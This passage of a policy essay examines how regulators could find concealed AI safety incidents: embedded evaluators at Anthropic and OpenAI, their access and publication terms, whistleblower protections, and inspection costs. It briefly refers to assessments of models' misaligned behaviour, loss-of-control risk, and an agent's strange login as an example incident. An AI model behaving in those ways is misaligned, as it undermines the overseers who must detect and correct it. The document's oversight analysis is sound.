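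On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers access comparable to its own staff's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* notes that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station permanently inside large banks.

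Anthropic could end this arrangement, though, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away. The privilege exception could also hinder a search for withheld reports. If a lawyer decides that an event is not reportable, the company may treat the reasons as privileged, and the evaluator would see the event but not the explanation. A law could prevent this by requiring companies to record their reasons in the register.

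Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs the company's permission to publish. The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

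Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than Altman promised. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI will choose which employees the team can speak to. If any other employee approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx.

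Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Zvi describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They will cover how models behave and whether the company's tests and monitors work. That could reveal an unreported event, but nobody is assigned to look for one.

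Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI replied to such criticism that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. The four assessments may well be valuable for their own purposes, but an inspector looking for withheld reports could not let the company choose whom to interview.

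**The White House accord.** Six companies signed the accord in September 2026, which encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, so it may have had some influence. Some of the other signatories had already accepted outside scrutiny. In early 2026, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in an assessment of the risks from their internal agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies allowed more access and editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

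METR has since published *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a proposal for analysing a developer's internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's new assessment is less extensive than METR had proposed. The assessment covers misaligned behaviour in one large training run, so it could miss an incident in another run.

### Employees who report concealed events

An employee may know about an event that is missing from both the register and the logs. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may disclose information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Withholding a report is a violation,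 so a covered employee could disclose it.

Developers may not retaliate against covered employees, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Covered employees can sue a developer that does and ask a court for an injunction, and developers must tell them about these rights. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

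The definition leaves out many people who might notice an incident. For example, an engineer who maintains the company's servers may see an agent's strange login but have no responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected legal violation to the government, so it would protect the engineer for disclosing that the company had withheld a required report. It would help the engineer less if the event was dangerous but not legally reportable.

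The EU's rules cover more people. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to violations of the Act. The directive protects contractors, former employees, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work. They can report it inside the company or directly to an authority, and can go public in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger or an authority fails to act in time. They can also report reasonable suspicions and attempts to conceal a breach. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. But national laws put the directive's protections into effect, so an engineer in San Francisco might be able to use the channel but find it hard to enforce those protections against an American employer.

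There is little evidence yet that either system reveals concealed AI incidents. Evidence from other industries is more encouraging. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had revealed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41%. SB 53 offers no such reward. The study also includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so it cannot show how many stayed hidden.

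A tip can be particularly useful to an authority that has inspection powers. In 2015, Erika Cheung, a former employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Its inspectors visited the same month and found problems they judged an immediate danger to patients. Cal OES, which has no express inspection power, could do less with an equally good tip about an AI developer.

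Fear of dismissal can also keep employees quiet. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. A law that gives evaluators the job of inspecting incident records should also protect employees who talk to them.

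### Trade secrets, privacy and staff

Developers have good reasons to restrict access to their records. Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, and an incident file may describe an unfixed security flaw. OpenAI let METR quote only 30 passages of the models' raw reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase some of the others. An inspector has less need to quote, because the regulator needs the reviewers' decisions and enough evidence to defend them. Reviewers could read the records on the developer's premises and take away only their classifications and copies of the disputed files.

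Outside reviewers can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and, separately, probed its public systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. A regulator that held incident files from every frontier developer would be a more attractive target, which is another reason to leave most of the files with the developers.

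Privacy is a greater problem for incidents that involve customers. Logs of a chatbot helping somebody plan an attack would contain that person's messages, and perhaps details about other people. METR may be unable to check how Anthropic classified such events, because its access there excludes customer data. A government inspector could see records with names and account details removed, and ask for them only when the classification depended on them. European data protection law generally requires similar restraint by limiting officials to the personal data they need.

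Finally, the regulator needs enough skilled reviewers. If two reviewers each spend four hours on every one of the 149 sampled records, inspecting one developer takes 1,192 hours, or about 30 weeks of work for one person. Five developers would require between three and four full-time reviewers, not counting any interviews or log searches. AI companies pay people with the necessary skills far more than a state emergency office can.

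The developers could pay for the inspections. According to KPMG, at least one of the three American state laws already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering it. Paying the regulator is safer than paying an auditor directly, because the developer then cannot reward a lenient auditor with more work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that for outside evaluators too, "the problem, as always, is money." A state with a small budget could inspect one randomly chosen developer a year and keep the rest of its reviewers' time for tips from employees.
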